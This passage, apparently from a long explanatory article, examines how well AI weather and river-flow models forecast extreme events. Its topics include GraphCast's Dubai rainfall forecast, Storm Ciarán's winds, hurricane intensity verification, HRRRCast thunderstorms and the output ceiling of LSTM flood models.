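To test whether GraphCast had relied on those storms, the researchers capped rainfall in its training data at 30 mm per 12 hours for similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the Dubai data unchanged. Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have taken too much computing power, so they trained the existing network further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

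This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on rain in other places, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. In the hurricane experiment the researchers deleted strong storms, whereas here they kept them and gave them false rainfall totals. Even a network that can extrapolate could have learned from the altered data that such storms never bring more than 30 mm.

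Sun and colleagues also examined the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought about 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The heaviest in GraphCast's training data had brought 126 mm, so none was a gray swan. Yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. The researchers take this as a further sign that the model cannot extrapolate, since it forecasts even rare events within its training range poorly. But they chose the storms by how much rain had fallen, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too.

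They attribute part of the shortfall to *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. Heavy rain is concentrated in small areas, so smoothing lowers its peaks. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support this explanation. The one-day forecast peaked at 44 mm, well above the old local maximum, so the storm's rarity was probably not the main reason the five-day forecast was low.

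In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised the Dubai study under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The headline is broader than the result, which concerns an event that was unprecedented in one region.

### Synthetic extremes as training data

Giving rare events more weight in training can help when the data contain a few of them, but not when they contain none. Generative AI models could supply the missing examples by producing artificial storms, but according to Sun and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that such models produce physically realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

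They consider physics-based models more promising, but producing a storm that occurs once in a thousand years may require simulating thousands of years, which takes a lot of computing. *Rare-event sampling* reduces the computing needed by focusing it on the simulations most likely to produce such a storm. For example, researchers might start 1,000 simulations with slightly different conditions, estimate after a while which ones are heading towards an extreme storm, and replace the less promising half with slightly altered copies of the rest. Each simulation then counts for half as much as before when they calculate probabilities. If the estimates are good, ten rounds concentrate the simulations on outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000.

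An AI model can supply the estimates because it can run many quick forecasts from the current state of each simulation. The physics-based model still produces the storms that researchers add to the AI model's training data. An AI model that underestimates gray swans may still be useful here, because it only has to rank the simulations. A poor ranking wastes computing time but does not create an unphysical storm. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, with an AI emulator, a fast network that imitates PlaSim.

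Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real hurricanes instead. They use a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each small change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, and they adjust those conditions step by step towards a chosen result. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but after small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west towards the United States coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes. They list training data among the possible uses, but a storm made this way is only as realistic as the model that simulated it.

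There is still little evidence that a few synthetic examples are enough. A press release from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), reports that as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans, but it does not give the size of the improvement or describe the test. The single-ocean results are consistent with this, but noWP and noNA were trained on far more than five strong storms, all from ERA5. Synthetic storms also have to fit into realistic global snapshots, which Sun and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

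### AIRWIE and the difficulty of a standing benchmark

Most tests of extremes use models that have already been trained. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), for example, scores existing forecasts from models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS on a set of high-impact events. It can show where a model does badly, but it can't vary the training data, which the developers chose.

In 2026 Nath and colleagues proposed AIRWIE, a benchmark for which developers would withhold an agreed set of iconic extreme events from training. Every new model could then be tested on the same events to see how well it forecasts weather missing from its training data.

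The hurricane experiment suggests how hard such a benchmark would be to run. Developers cannot simply remove an event from a trained network, so they would have to train each model a second time from scratch. Weather services want the worst storms in the training data of the models they use, so the benchmark would have to test a separate version of each model, trained without those storms, instead of the one that issues forecasts.

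The organisers would also have to decide how much to delete. Leaving out the 2021 heatwave in north-western North America but keeping similar heatwaves elsewhere would test translocation. Testing extrapolation would require deleting every comparable event worldwide and the hours leading up to it. For noTC, this removed a quarter of the data. Developers would have to apply the same deletions to any other dataset they used, such as the HRES-fc0 data that some use for fine-tuning.

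Famous disasters are also a small sample. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the benchmark would need ordinary days too, including some when a disaster looked possible but did not happen.

### From FourCastNet to current ensembles

FourCastNet dates from 2022, and the experiment covered only one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness, because they too learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past examples, without using physical equations. They also cite a comparison in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models. But they say that extending the result to other models and other kinds of weather is speculation, and that some extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples than hurricanes are.

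Probabilistic training might not solve the problem. An ensemble model trained on the CRPS learns how often each outcome followed similar conditions in its data. If no tropical storm in those data deepened past 988 hPa, the forecasts with the best training score would give almost no probability to a deeper one. The random variation in such a model might still produce stronger storms, but only retraining an ensemble model without those storms would show whether it produces them in the right situations. The 255 noTC forecasts for each storm do not test this, because they came from deterministic networks with varied starting states.

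Recent tests of finished ensembles do not settle the question either. The probabilistic models that beat the IFS ensemble on heat records in October 2026 may have benefited from similar heat elsewhere in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested the operational AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They improved on the IFS ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally, but their training data included strong cyclones.

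Four decades of global data include many category 5 hurricanes, so a typical one is not a gray swan for those models. The noTC result suggests that they may fail to forecast storms stronger than any in that record, and kinds of extreme weather with no close counterpart anywhere in it.

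## Storm winds, hurricane strength and heavy snow in real forecasts

FourCastNet, retrained without strong hurricanes, still predicted the paths of the strongest storms but not their strength. AI models with complete training data have often failed to predict the strength of real storms too. Developers have since fixed this problem for some kinds of weather but not others.

### Storm Ciarán, November 2023

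Storm Ciarán reached northern France and southern England on the night of 1–2 November 2023. Gusts reached 207 km/h on the coast of Brittany. The storm killed at least 16 people in northern Europe and cut off electricity to about 1.2 million French households. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compares physics-based forecasts of the storm with those of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. The AI models started from ECMWF's analysis, and their training data ended before 2023.

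Two days ahead, the AI models predicted the storm's track about as well as the physics-based models did, and they also predicted how fast it would deepen. The pressure at its centre fell by 34 hPa in a day, to 954 hPa, and the AI forecasts for the end of that period ranged from 951 to 955 hPa. They were this close even though England had never recorded such a low pressure in November. Charlton-Perez and colleagues point out that ERA5 contains many winter storms that developed in a similar way.

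The wind forecasts were much worse. The table gives the highest wind speed 10 metres above the ground at the storm's peak, in forecasts that started 48 hours earlier:

| Source | Highest wind (m/s) |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's analysis | 34 |
| ERA5 | 30 |
| HRES forecast | 36 |
| Five other physics-based forecasts | 30–40 |
| Four AI forecasts | 25–26 |

The AI models forecast winds about a quarter weaker than those in ECMWF's analysis and 4–5 m/s weaker than those in ERA5, their own training data. This shortfall matters because analysts often assume that storm losses rise with the cube of the amount by which gusts exceed a local threshold. If 26 m/s and 34 m/s were gust speeds and the threshold were 20 m/s, a forecast of 26 m/s would imply about 8% of the losses expected at 34 m/s.

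The winds missing from the AI forecasts were in a narrow band south-west of the storm's centre, close to a sharp front that wrapped around it. The AI models put strong winds in the right area, but their fronts were too weak and too wide. Even in forecasts started only a day before the peak, winds about a kilometre above the ground were 4–8 m/s too slow. Charlton-Perez and colleagues found no clear sign that the models had broken the physical balance between wind and pressure. They think the weak winds more likely came from errors in the gradient and curvature of the pressure pattern itself.

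### The double penalty

Weak, wide fronts are to be expected from squared-error training when a storm's exact position is uncertain. Suppose a band of wind 10 m/s stronger than its surroundings is one grid cell wide and equally likely to cross any of four neighbouring cells. A forecaster who draws a sharp band in the wrong cell makes two errors of 10 m/s, one in the cell the band crossed and one in the cell where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*.

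| Forecast | Expected total squared error | Highest wind above surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp band in one of the four cells | 150 | 10 m/s |
| No band at all | 100 | 0 m/s |
| The same weak wind in all four cells | 75 | 2.5 m/s |

The sharp forecast has an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 200 otherwise, for an average of 150. Only this forecast of the three shows how strong the wind will be, but it has the worst score. A network trained on squared error will therefore learn to spread the band out.

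The right amount of blurring depends on the uncertainty. If the band has a 90% chance of crossing one cell and a 10% chance of crossing the next, the best forecast is 9 m/s in the first and 1 m/s in the second, so the peak loses only a tenth of its strength. Forecasters knew Ciarán's track well two days ahead, but an error of a few tens of kilometres is enough to misplace such a narrow band. Blurring could therefore explain part of the shortfall. But it should have been weaker one day ahead, so the shortfall at that range suggests that the networks also reproduced fine detail poorly.

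### What a coarse grid can explain

These AI models work on a grid of about 28 km, and a cell average cannot show a peak much narrower than the cell. The problem is worst for hurricanes, whose strongest winds form a tight ring around the eye. Training data on a coarse grid, such as ERA5, also miss these peaks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the highest ERA5 wind around the cyclones of 2021–2023 averaged only 16.6 m/s, although every storm in the sample reached at least 33 m/s at some stage of its life.

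For Ciarán, however, grid spacing does not fully explain why the AI models' winds were too weak. The British, Japanese and American models in the comparison had grids of 20–27 km, and ECMWF's older system, which produced ERA5, has a 31 km grid, yet none of them underestimated the winds in this way. Charlton-Perez and colleagues conclude that training on ERA5 is unlikely to be the cause either, because forecasts made with the ERA5 system had strong enough winds.

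A South Korean study of heavy rain had a similar result. According to Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested GraphCast on ten of the country's wettest days in the summer of 2020. GraphCast reproduced the pattern of rain across the country slightly better than a physics-based regional model on a similar grid, with a typical correlation of 0.54 against 0.46. But it missed peaks of more than 100 mm on eight of the ten days.

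Much of the missing rain should have fallen over mountains. Rain gauges there collected about 20 mm more per day than gauges in a comparison region. The regional model predicted a difference of 14 mm. GraphCast predicted 8 mm, even though it brought almost as much moisture to the area. Finer versions of the regional model kept their advantage after the researchers averaged the results onto a 27 km grid. The researchers had chosen the days for their heavy rain, which makes any forecast that avoids extremes look bad, and the two models differed in other ways too. Still, the regional model did better on the peaks when tested on the same days.

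A finer grid may still help. Microsoft's Aurora model can forecast on a grid of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 km at the equator. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora was the only AI model to estimate Ciarán's maximum wind accurately. Its developers ran it without one of its usual components to help it with extremes, and they already knew how the storm had turned out. Aurora also differs from GraphCast in much more than its grid, so the result shows that an AI model can produce winds as strong as Ciarán's, but not which difference explains the improvement.

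### Hurricane forecasts in 2023

Hurricanes offer better evidence than a single windstorm because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks every forecast by the same rules. It measures a storm's intensity by its highest one-minute average wind. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's path and strength and compare the forecasts with this "best track". They also calculate the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of earlier storms, and a model has skill only if its error is smaller than the baseline's.

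*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) applied these rules to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet for the northern-hemisphere storms of May to November 2023. The AI models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models. Adding them to the NHC's consensus, which combines several models' forecasts, reduced its track errors at longer lead times by up to 11%. The NHC's five-day track forecasts have improved by about 2% a year since 2001, so an 11% reduction equals more than five years of progress at that rate.

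The intensity forecasts, by contrast, were worse than the baseline. The AI models almost always weakened the storm, especially in the first 24 hours. A forecast of the conditional mean should lose strength gradually, as the storm's future becomes less certain. An early drop suggests instead that the networks were moving each storm towards the weak cyclones in their training data. (The researchers also had to discard three runs of the original FourCastNet in which winds passed 500 knots, over 900 km/h, so not every error was on the low side.)

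### DeepMind's cyclone model

In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a model made for tropical cyclones. Its developers trained it on global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), a report by the Miami television station Local 10. The records include estimates of the storms' actual strength, which ERA5 does not provide.

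Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the NHC's review of the 2025 season, give average errors for about 100 Atlantic forecasts three days ahead. In metric units they are:

| | Track error (km) | Intensity error (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 151 | 27 |
| DeepMind's model | 123 | 27 |
| HFAI, a regional hurricane model | 198 | 30 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 190 | 55 |
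| GFS, the US global physics-based model | 238 | 48 |
| Simple baseline | 544 | 57 |

DeepMind's model matched the human forecasters on intensity at this range and beat every other individual model in the table. Its intensity errors were slightly smaller than those of the official forecasts between 36 and 60 hours ahead, but larger at 12 hours and at five days. The season was also a hard test, since three of its five hurricanes reached category 5 and the baseline's intensity errors were up to 90% larger than in the previous five years.

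In the eastern Pacific, where intensity was easier to predict than usual, the model did less well. Its error three days ahead was 24 km/h, compared with 19 km/h for the official forecast, 22 km/h for the best regional hurricane model and 36 km/h for the baseline. The official forecast is not a fully independent comparison in either ocean, because NHC forecasters began using AI models in the 2025 season.

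ECMWF's physics-based model barely improved on the baseline for Atlantic intensity, so global models in general, not only AI ones, tend to forecast hurricanes too weak. ECMWF's AI model had the same fault in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it predicted tracks better than the physics-based model but had essentially no skill on intensity. DeepMind's model and ECMWF's AI model differ in design as well as in training data, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But the comparison does show that a model trained on past data can predict hurricane strength.

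Developers can also correct a general model's output afterwards. In *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, a well-designed correction made Pangu-Weather's inaccurate intensity forecasts as good as or better than those of much more sophisticated models. *AIFS-TC* (2026) likewise describes intensity forecasts with a simple correction as competitive with the best operational ones. For such corrections to work, the raw forecasts must contain some information about storm strength.

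Specialised training has closed the gap in average intensity error that DeMaria and colleagues found. But a model can have a low average error and still miss rapid intensification, which the NHC defines as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours. Such episodes made up about a tenth of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The DeepMind figures are for an ensemble average, which tends to hide rapid strengthening that only some members predict.

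Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts detected more cases of rapid intensification than the computer models did. But that comparison pools the 2023–2025 seasons, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of 2025. According to slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, and the human forecasters predicted rapid strengthening to category 4 five days before landfall.

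Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error of all publicly available models across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to verification data reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The NHC did not publish its review of the 2025 season until March 2026, so an official comparison of intensity forecasts for 2026 may be some months away.

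### Ensembles that place the wind well but keep it weak

General-purpose AI ensembles have not caught up in the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compared the operational version of GenCast and FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on the cyclones of 2025. For each storm, the researchers made a probability map from the members' predicted positions and checked the probability at the storm's true position. FGN did better than the IFS ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%. The score covers only members in which the storm existed, but the storm also existed in more of the AI members than of the IFS members.

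The researchers then tested whether each model put the strongest winds in the right place, regardless of their speed. They marked the windiest tenth of each model's own values and compared the marked areas with the windiest tenth in HRES-fc0. A model's score therefore doesn't fall if all its winds are 20% too weak. FGN came first at nearly all lead times, GenCast second and the IFS ensemble last.

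The ranking changed for peak wind speed. Both AI models underestimated it at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0. The researchers took the peak from each member before averaging, so disagreement among members about the storm's position cannot have caused the underestimate. Squared-error training cannot explain it either, because both models are trained to produce a range of outcomes rather than a single mean forecast. The predicted intensities stayed close to those in ERA5 even after the developers fine-tuned both models on HRES-fc0, which suggests that some of the underestimate comes from the earlier training on ERA5.

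The deficit in ordinary storm winds is therefore smaller than it was for Ciarán, because these models predict the location of strong winds better than the physics-based ensemble does, but some deficit remains. The deterministic models gave similar results in the global tests of wind records, where HRES had the lowest errors on the records that occurred.

### Thunderstorms and heavy rain

Thunderstorms are smaller than hurricanes and harder to place, so the double penalty is severe. HRRRCast, an experimental AI system from NOAA, forecasts thunderstorms for the United States on a 3 km grid. It learned to imitate HRRR, a physics-based model with the same grid, and uses diffusion to produce an ensemble. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe the changes they made to improve HRRRCast's forecasts of extremes, and the results up to October 2026, in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional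 Weather Forecasting*.

One change was to the training score. More than 90% of the training samples contained only light rain or weak radar echoes, so a plain squared error mostly rewarded accuracy in quiet weather. The developers therefore gave errors in rare, intense rain and radar echoes up to three times the normal weight. In trials on a 6 km version, this consistently improved forecasts above high thresholds, particularly after the first few hours. A weight of five added little for rain and made the distribution of radar echoes less realistic. Another formula, whose weights rose without a cap, replaced a low bias with a high one, producing rain and echoes that were far too strong.

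Training on the full 3 km grid instead of every second point also improved forecasts of radar echoes at every threshold. Carpenter and colleagues measured this with the *fractions skill score*, which compares the share of an area with intense weather in the forecast and in the observations. This reduces the double penalty because individual cells do not have to match. Single HRRRCast forecasts of strong echoes (40 dBZ, typical of intense storms) were about as good as those of HRRR with a 6 km window and better with windows of 30 km or more.

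Other measurements explain the difference. HRRRCast generally placed storms more accurately than HRRR did but got their shapes wrong. It broke storms into fragments, so by one measure real storms were often 1.3 to 2 times as large as the forecast ones. HRRR instead merged storms into areas that were too large. Diffusion makes HRRRCast's storms sharper than squared-error averaging would, but their structure can still be wrong. The developers think one-hour time steps and imperfect training data contribute to this.

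HRRRCast's ensemble was also overconfident for three-hour rainfall, with a spread far smaller than its error. The developers trained a separate version on the CRPS, which directly rewards a realistic spread. This version was better calibrated for most variables, but its members still agreed too closely on rain and radar reflectivity. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to the difficulty of rare, intense storms.

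Although HRRRCast is poorly calibrated, it predicted heavy rain better than HREF, an operational ensemble that combines several physics-based models, in a comparison from late July to early October 2026. For more than 25.4 mm (one inch) in three hours, HRRRCast had the better Brier score at every lead time. When HREF gave its highest probabilities of such rain, that much rain fell in only about 16% of cases, compared with 39% for HRRRCast. HREF had too much spread, whereas HRRRCast had too little, and HREF's probabilities were more reliable for light and moderate rain. The test covers only one summer and early autumn, and HRRRCast's developers ran it.

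### The blizzard of February 2026

In February 2026 a blizzard left 20 inches (51 cm) of snow in New York's Central Park, the ninth-largest snowfall on record in Manhattan. In the radio commentary *AI and weather forecasts*, Simon says that GFS predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models were "less certain". He presents the storm as a gray swan, but Manhattan has recorded eight larger snowfalls, so it was rare rather than unprecedented.

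The account is hard to assess because it doesn't name the AI models or give their snow totals or probabilities. "Less certain" could mean that several models disagreed, that their forecasts changed from day to day, or that an ensemble gave heavy snow a moderate probability. A single GFS run gives no probability, so its forecast can look certain whatever the true odds are. Errors in a coastal snowstorm's location are also hard to separate from errors in its strength, because a small shift in track can determine whether a city gets heavy snow, rain or very little precipitation.

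A lower probability would not necessarily have been a mistake either. If the true chance of heavy snow was 60%, a forecaster who said 60% was right, even though one who said 95% looks better now that the snow has fallen. This is the forecaster's dilemma, and it arises whenever forecasts are judged on a storm that people remember because it happened.

A detailed study of one storm, Ciarán, showed that four AI models could predict the track and central pressure correctly and still miss the damaging winds. It also showed that a coarse grid alone did not cause the error, because physics-based models with similar grids did not make it. The study could not show how often such errors occur, and Charlton-Perez and colleagues thought it premature to rank the four AI models on one case. No comparison of this kind has been published for the blizzard. To find out whether AI models are worse at predicting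 heavy snow, researchers would have to score forecasts for whole winters, including the storms that GFS predicted for the city but that missed it.

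## River floods and the built-in ceiling of a neural network

Zhang and colleagues suggested, but could not prove, that AI weather models have a soft cap on their forecasts. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the neural network hydrologists most often use to forecast rivers, has a hard limit that follows from its equations. Once an LSTM has been trained, its forecast cannot exceed a fixed value, however much rain falls. This limit matters in practice if real floods come close to that value.

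### From rain to river flow

Only part of the rain and snow that falls on a river's catchment (the land that drains into it, also called its basin) reaches the river quickly. The rest soaks into the soil, evaporates or stays on the ground as snow, sometimes for months. A model must therefore track past weather as well as today's rain. Traditional "conceptual" models do this with a few imaginary buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater, which fill and drain according to simple formulas.

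An LSTM has a set of memory cells instead of buckets, each holding one number. It typically reads a year of daily rain, temperature and other weather, together with fixed facts about the catchment such as its area, slope and soil. Each day it updates every cell:

new memory = f × old memory + i × g

hidden value = o × tanh(new memory)

Here g is the new information, a number between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, control how much the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The network calculates all four from the day's inputs and its hidden values from the day before. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

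The forecast is a weighted sum of the hidden values h plus a constant b, called the bias:

forecast = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A cell's value might rise during snowfall and fall in a thaw, like the level in a bucket. But the value has no physical unit, and the network doesn't have to account for every millimetre of water. The forecast is usually in millimetres per day, which is the day's river flow divided by the area of the catchment, so it can be compared directly with rainfall.

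### Why the forecast has a ceiling

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive the limit. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum can exceed the size of its weight, and

forecast < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|.

Rain does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose a network has three cells, a bias of 5 mm/day and weights of 40, −20 and 10 mm/day. Its ceiling is 5 + 40 + 20 + 10 = 75 mm/day. With the output gates fully open, doubling the memories has less and less effect:

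| Memory values | Forecast (mm/day) |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 58.31 |
| 2, −2, 2 | 72.48 |
| 4, −4, 4 | 74.95 |

The limit is tighter for a one-day storm. Since i is below 1 and g lies between −1 and 1, a single day adds less than 1 to a cell's memory. If all three cells start at zero, the forecast after one day of rain stays below 58.31 mm/day, however heavy the rain is.

The equations guarantee a ceiling but don't set its height, because training could make the weights arbitrarily large if that reduced the average error. The height therefore depends on the training data and on how much the training score rewards accuracy in large floods.

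### Extreme rain in Swiss catchments

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs of 64 cells each on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments. The ceiling, or the highest flow a network could predict, averaged 73 mm/day. The training data included 66 days above 73 mm/day, among them a flood of 183 mm/day on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. The networks could not reproduce these floods, although they had trained on each of them 20 times.

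Those 66 days made up about 0.01% of the training data. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting them might have worsened forecasts of ordinary days, but they could not separate this from the effects of squared-error training and noisy measurements.

The researchers then gave the trained networks more rain than had fallen. They chose 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the measured amounts, which ranged from 34 to 139 mm, with amounts that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years. For comparison, they ran a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conceptual bucket model, which then calculates the flow.

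The LSTMs' highest forecast was 60 mm/day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise it, although the most rain ever recorded in Switzerland in a whole year is 4,173 mm. The table shows how much the forecasts grew when the researchers replaced a 50-year one-day storm with a 300-year one:

| | Rain | LSTM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three events with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
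| Event with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

The forecasts levelled off at 60 mm/day, below the output formula's ceiling of 73 mm/day, so that ceiling is only part of the explanation. In the one-day storms, many cells were still well short of their limits, and heavier rain did not push them closer because the gates blocked much of the new information. Three-day storms brought more cells to their limits, as expected if each day can add only a limited amount.

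Nobody has measured how these rivers respond to such storms, so the experiment cannot show how large the error is. Hydrologists generally expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or rise as the soil fills up, but in the LSTMs it fell. The test was also harsh, because it applied rainfall from a single weather station to a whole catchment and left the other weather inputs unchanged. With the actual rainfall for the 201 days, the LSTMs had a lower RMSE than the hybrid model, 1.08 against 1.22 mm/day.

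### Attempts to raise the ceiling

Larger networks and more varied data both help. Baste and colleagues trained further networks with 256 cells, and others on Swiss and US catchments together (all figures in mm/day):

| Training data | Cells | Ceiling | Highest forecast in the rain test | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 64 | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| Swiss | 256 | 120 | 76 | 183 |
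| Swiss and US | 64 | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| Swiss and US | 256 | 193 | 110 | 299 |

The highest forecast rose more slowly than the ceiling and never reached the largest flood in the training data.

Changing the training score helped less. The researchers added a penalty for the largest error, which lifted the ceiling above 100 mm/day but raised the highest forecast only from 60 to 63 mm/day. The penalty also made the networks worse overall. Their median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the river's average flow.

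Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable. A newer design with exponential gates also needed stabilising steps, and its ceiling was lower, at 66 mm/day.

The hybrid model avoids the problem more directly. Its LSTM still saturates, but this limits only settings such as how fast a bucket drains, not the amount of water in the buckets. The model's highest forecast was 144 mm/day, and its forecasts kept growing roughly in line with the rain. However, its efficiency on real data was lower, at 0.79. In four catchments it did much worse than the LSTMs because its error kept growing over the test period, and a model that has to conserve water cannot correct an error in the water balance by adding or removing water.

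Another approach is to forecast a range of flows. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) combines a conceptual model with neural networks that predict quantiles, such as the flow that the river has a 95% chance of staying below. In tests in South Australia it captured peaks better, but it greatly overestimated some of them and raised false alarms. The paper's main measure for extremes was sensitivity, which does not count false alarms. Predicting quantiles does not by itself remove the ceiling. If each quantile is a weighted sum of the same hidden values, each has its own ceiling.

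### Floods withheld from training

Before the Swiss experiment tested how networks respond to invented storms, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) used real floods in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. For each of 498 US catchments, they trained the networks only on years without a flood larger than the five-year flood, which a river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any year. They then tested the networks on years from 1996 to 2014 that did have a larger flood.

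They compared an ordinary LSTM with a version that conserves water, with the conceptual Sacramento model, and with the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes in more detail. The figures are medians across the catchments:

| | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% |
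| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

All four models underestimated high flows, but the ordinary LSTM underestimated them least. It also had the smallest average error on annual peak flow in most categories of flood, including floods rarer than once in a hundred years. The National Water Model was slightly better on floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, but its developers had calibrated it without withholding any floods for testing.

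The water-conserving LSTM is the most informative comparison. Its forecast is a sum of actual outflows, so it can grow with the rain without any fixed limit. If the ceiling had been the main obstacle in these floods, this version should have had an advantage. Instead it underestimated high flows by more than the ordinary LSTM did, which surprised Frame and colleagues. (The two networks also differ in other ways, including the number of cells.)

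However, the test was easier than it sounds because Frame and colleagues withheld the floods that were large for each catchment. A 50-year flood in a dry catchment may carry less water per square kilometre than an ordinary wet-season flood elsewhere. The network could therefore learn from other rivers, much as FourCastNet applied what it had learned from Atlantic hurricanes to Pacific typhoons. Floods in wet catchments also help to keep the network's ceiling high for all catchments.

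Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, ran a similar test on 531 US catchments with an LSTM, a hybrid model and a conceptual model. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, the difference in percentage error between the LSTM and the hybrid model was smaller than the variation between training runs with different random starts, but the hybrid model produced higher peaks. Baste and colleagues point out that the LSTM's forecasts in this study had no upper tail, which the typical percentage error does not reveal. That error is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because it is calculated only for peaks that occurred.

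A forecaster without such a ceiling can also underestimate record floods. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), five large language models forecast floods using a library of past cases. All five did worst on floods beyond the historical record and underestimated the largest one, even though the system included a rule for extrapolating.

### Global flood forecasts

The best-known success of LSTMs is in places without river gauges, where engineers have no local records for calibrating a conventional model. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and Dube (2024) compared an LSTM-based system with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a leading conventional system. The AI system learned from data from 5,680 gauges, according to PreventionWeb's *AI could help predict floods where traditional methods struggle*. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days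 ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. It also predicted five-year floods about as accurately as GloFAS predicted one-year floods. Google used the model in a public warning service that covered more than 80 countries at the time.

The floods called "extreme" here have return periods of one to ten years, according to a summary by the engineering knowledge centre IKCEST. Most rivers have had several such floods within living memory, so we can infer little from the result about floods larger than any on record.

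*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical tests for river models, went much further by simulating artificial storms up to ten times the largest one. It used the publicly released weights of the model line behind the global system. Of 526 mm of added rain, only 35 mm, or 7%, ran off. The soil in the test could hold 320 mm, so the remaining 200 mm or so should have reached the river. The network passed tests of more ordinary behaviour, such as producing more runoff from a wetter catchment, but failed every test that used inputs outside its training range. With artificial inputs it behaved like an average catchment, so the 7% describes its general response rather than its accuracy on any real river. The figure also doesn't show whether the ceiling or the gates limited the forecast.

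### Real floods above the ceiling

Kratzert and colleagues counted how often measured river flows exceed the ceiling. They trained one LSTM on 531 US basins together and a separate LSTM for each basin, then compared the ceilings with ten years of daily flows from outside the training period. Across all the basins, only 10 daily flows exceeded the shared network's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin networks, or more than one day per basin per year.

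The ceiling can therefore prevent a network trained on one river from correctly forecasting floods that come almost every year. Researchers often train networks this way. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021–2023 and found that 122 used models trained on individual catchments. Conceptual models, by contrast, usually do best when hydrologists calibrate them to one river.

Nearly all floods stay below the ceiling of a network trained on hundreds of rivers. Because all the rivers share that ceiling, it matters mainly for small, steep or very wet catchments, where a single day can bring an exceptional flow for the area. But training on many catchments does not guarantee a high enough ceiling, since the Swiss networks' ceiling lay below dozens of floods in their own training data. Their forecasts also levelled off below the ceiling, so Kratzert and colleagues' count of 10 may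 understate how many floods were too large to forecast.

The limit matters more to engineers who size dams and bridges, because they ask what a 300-year storm would do. Baste and colleagues consider hybrid models more suitable for that purpose but still see advantages in LSTMs for daily flood forecasting.

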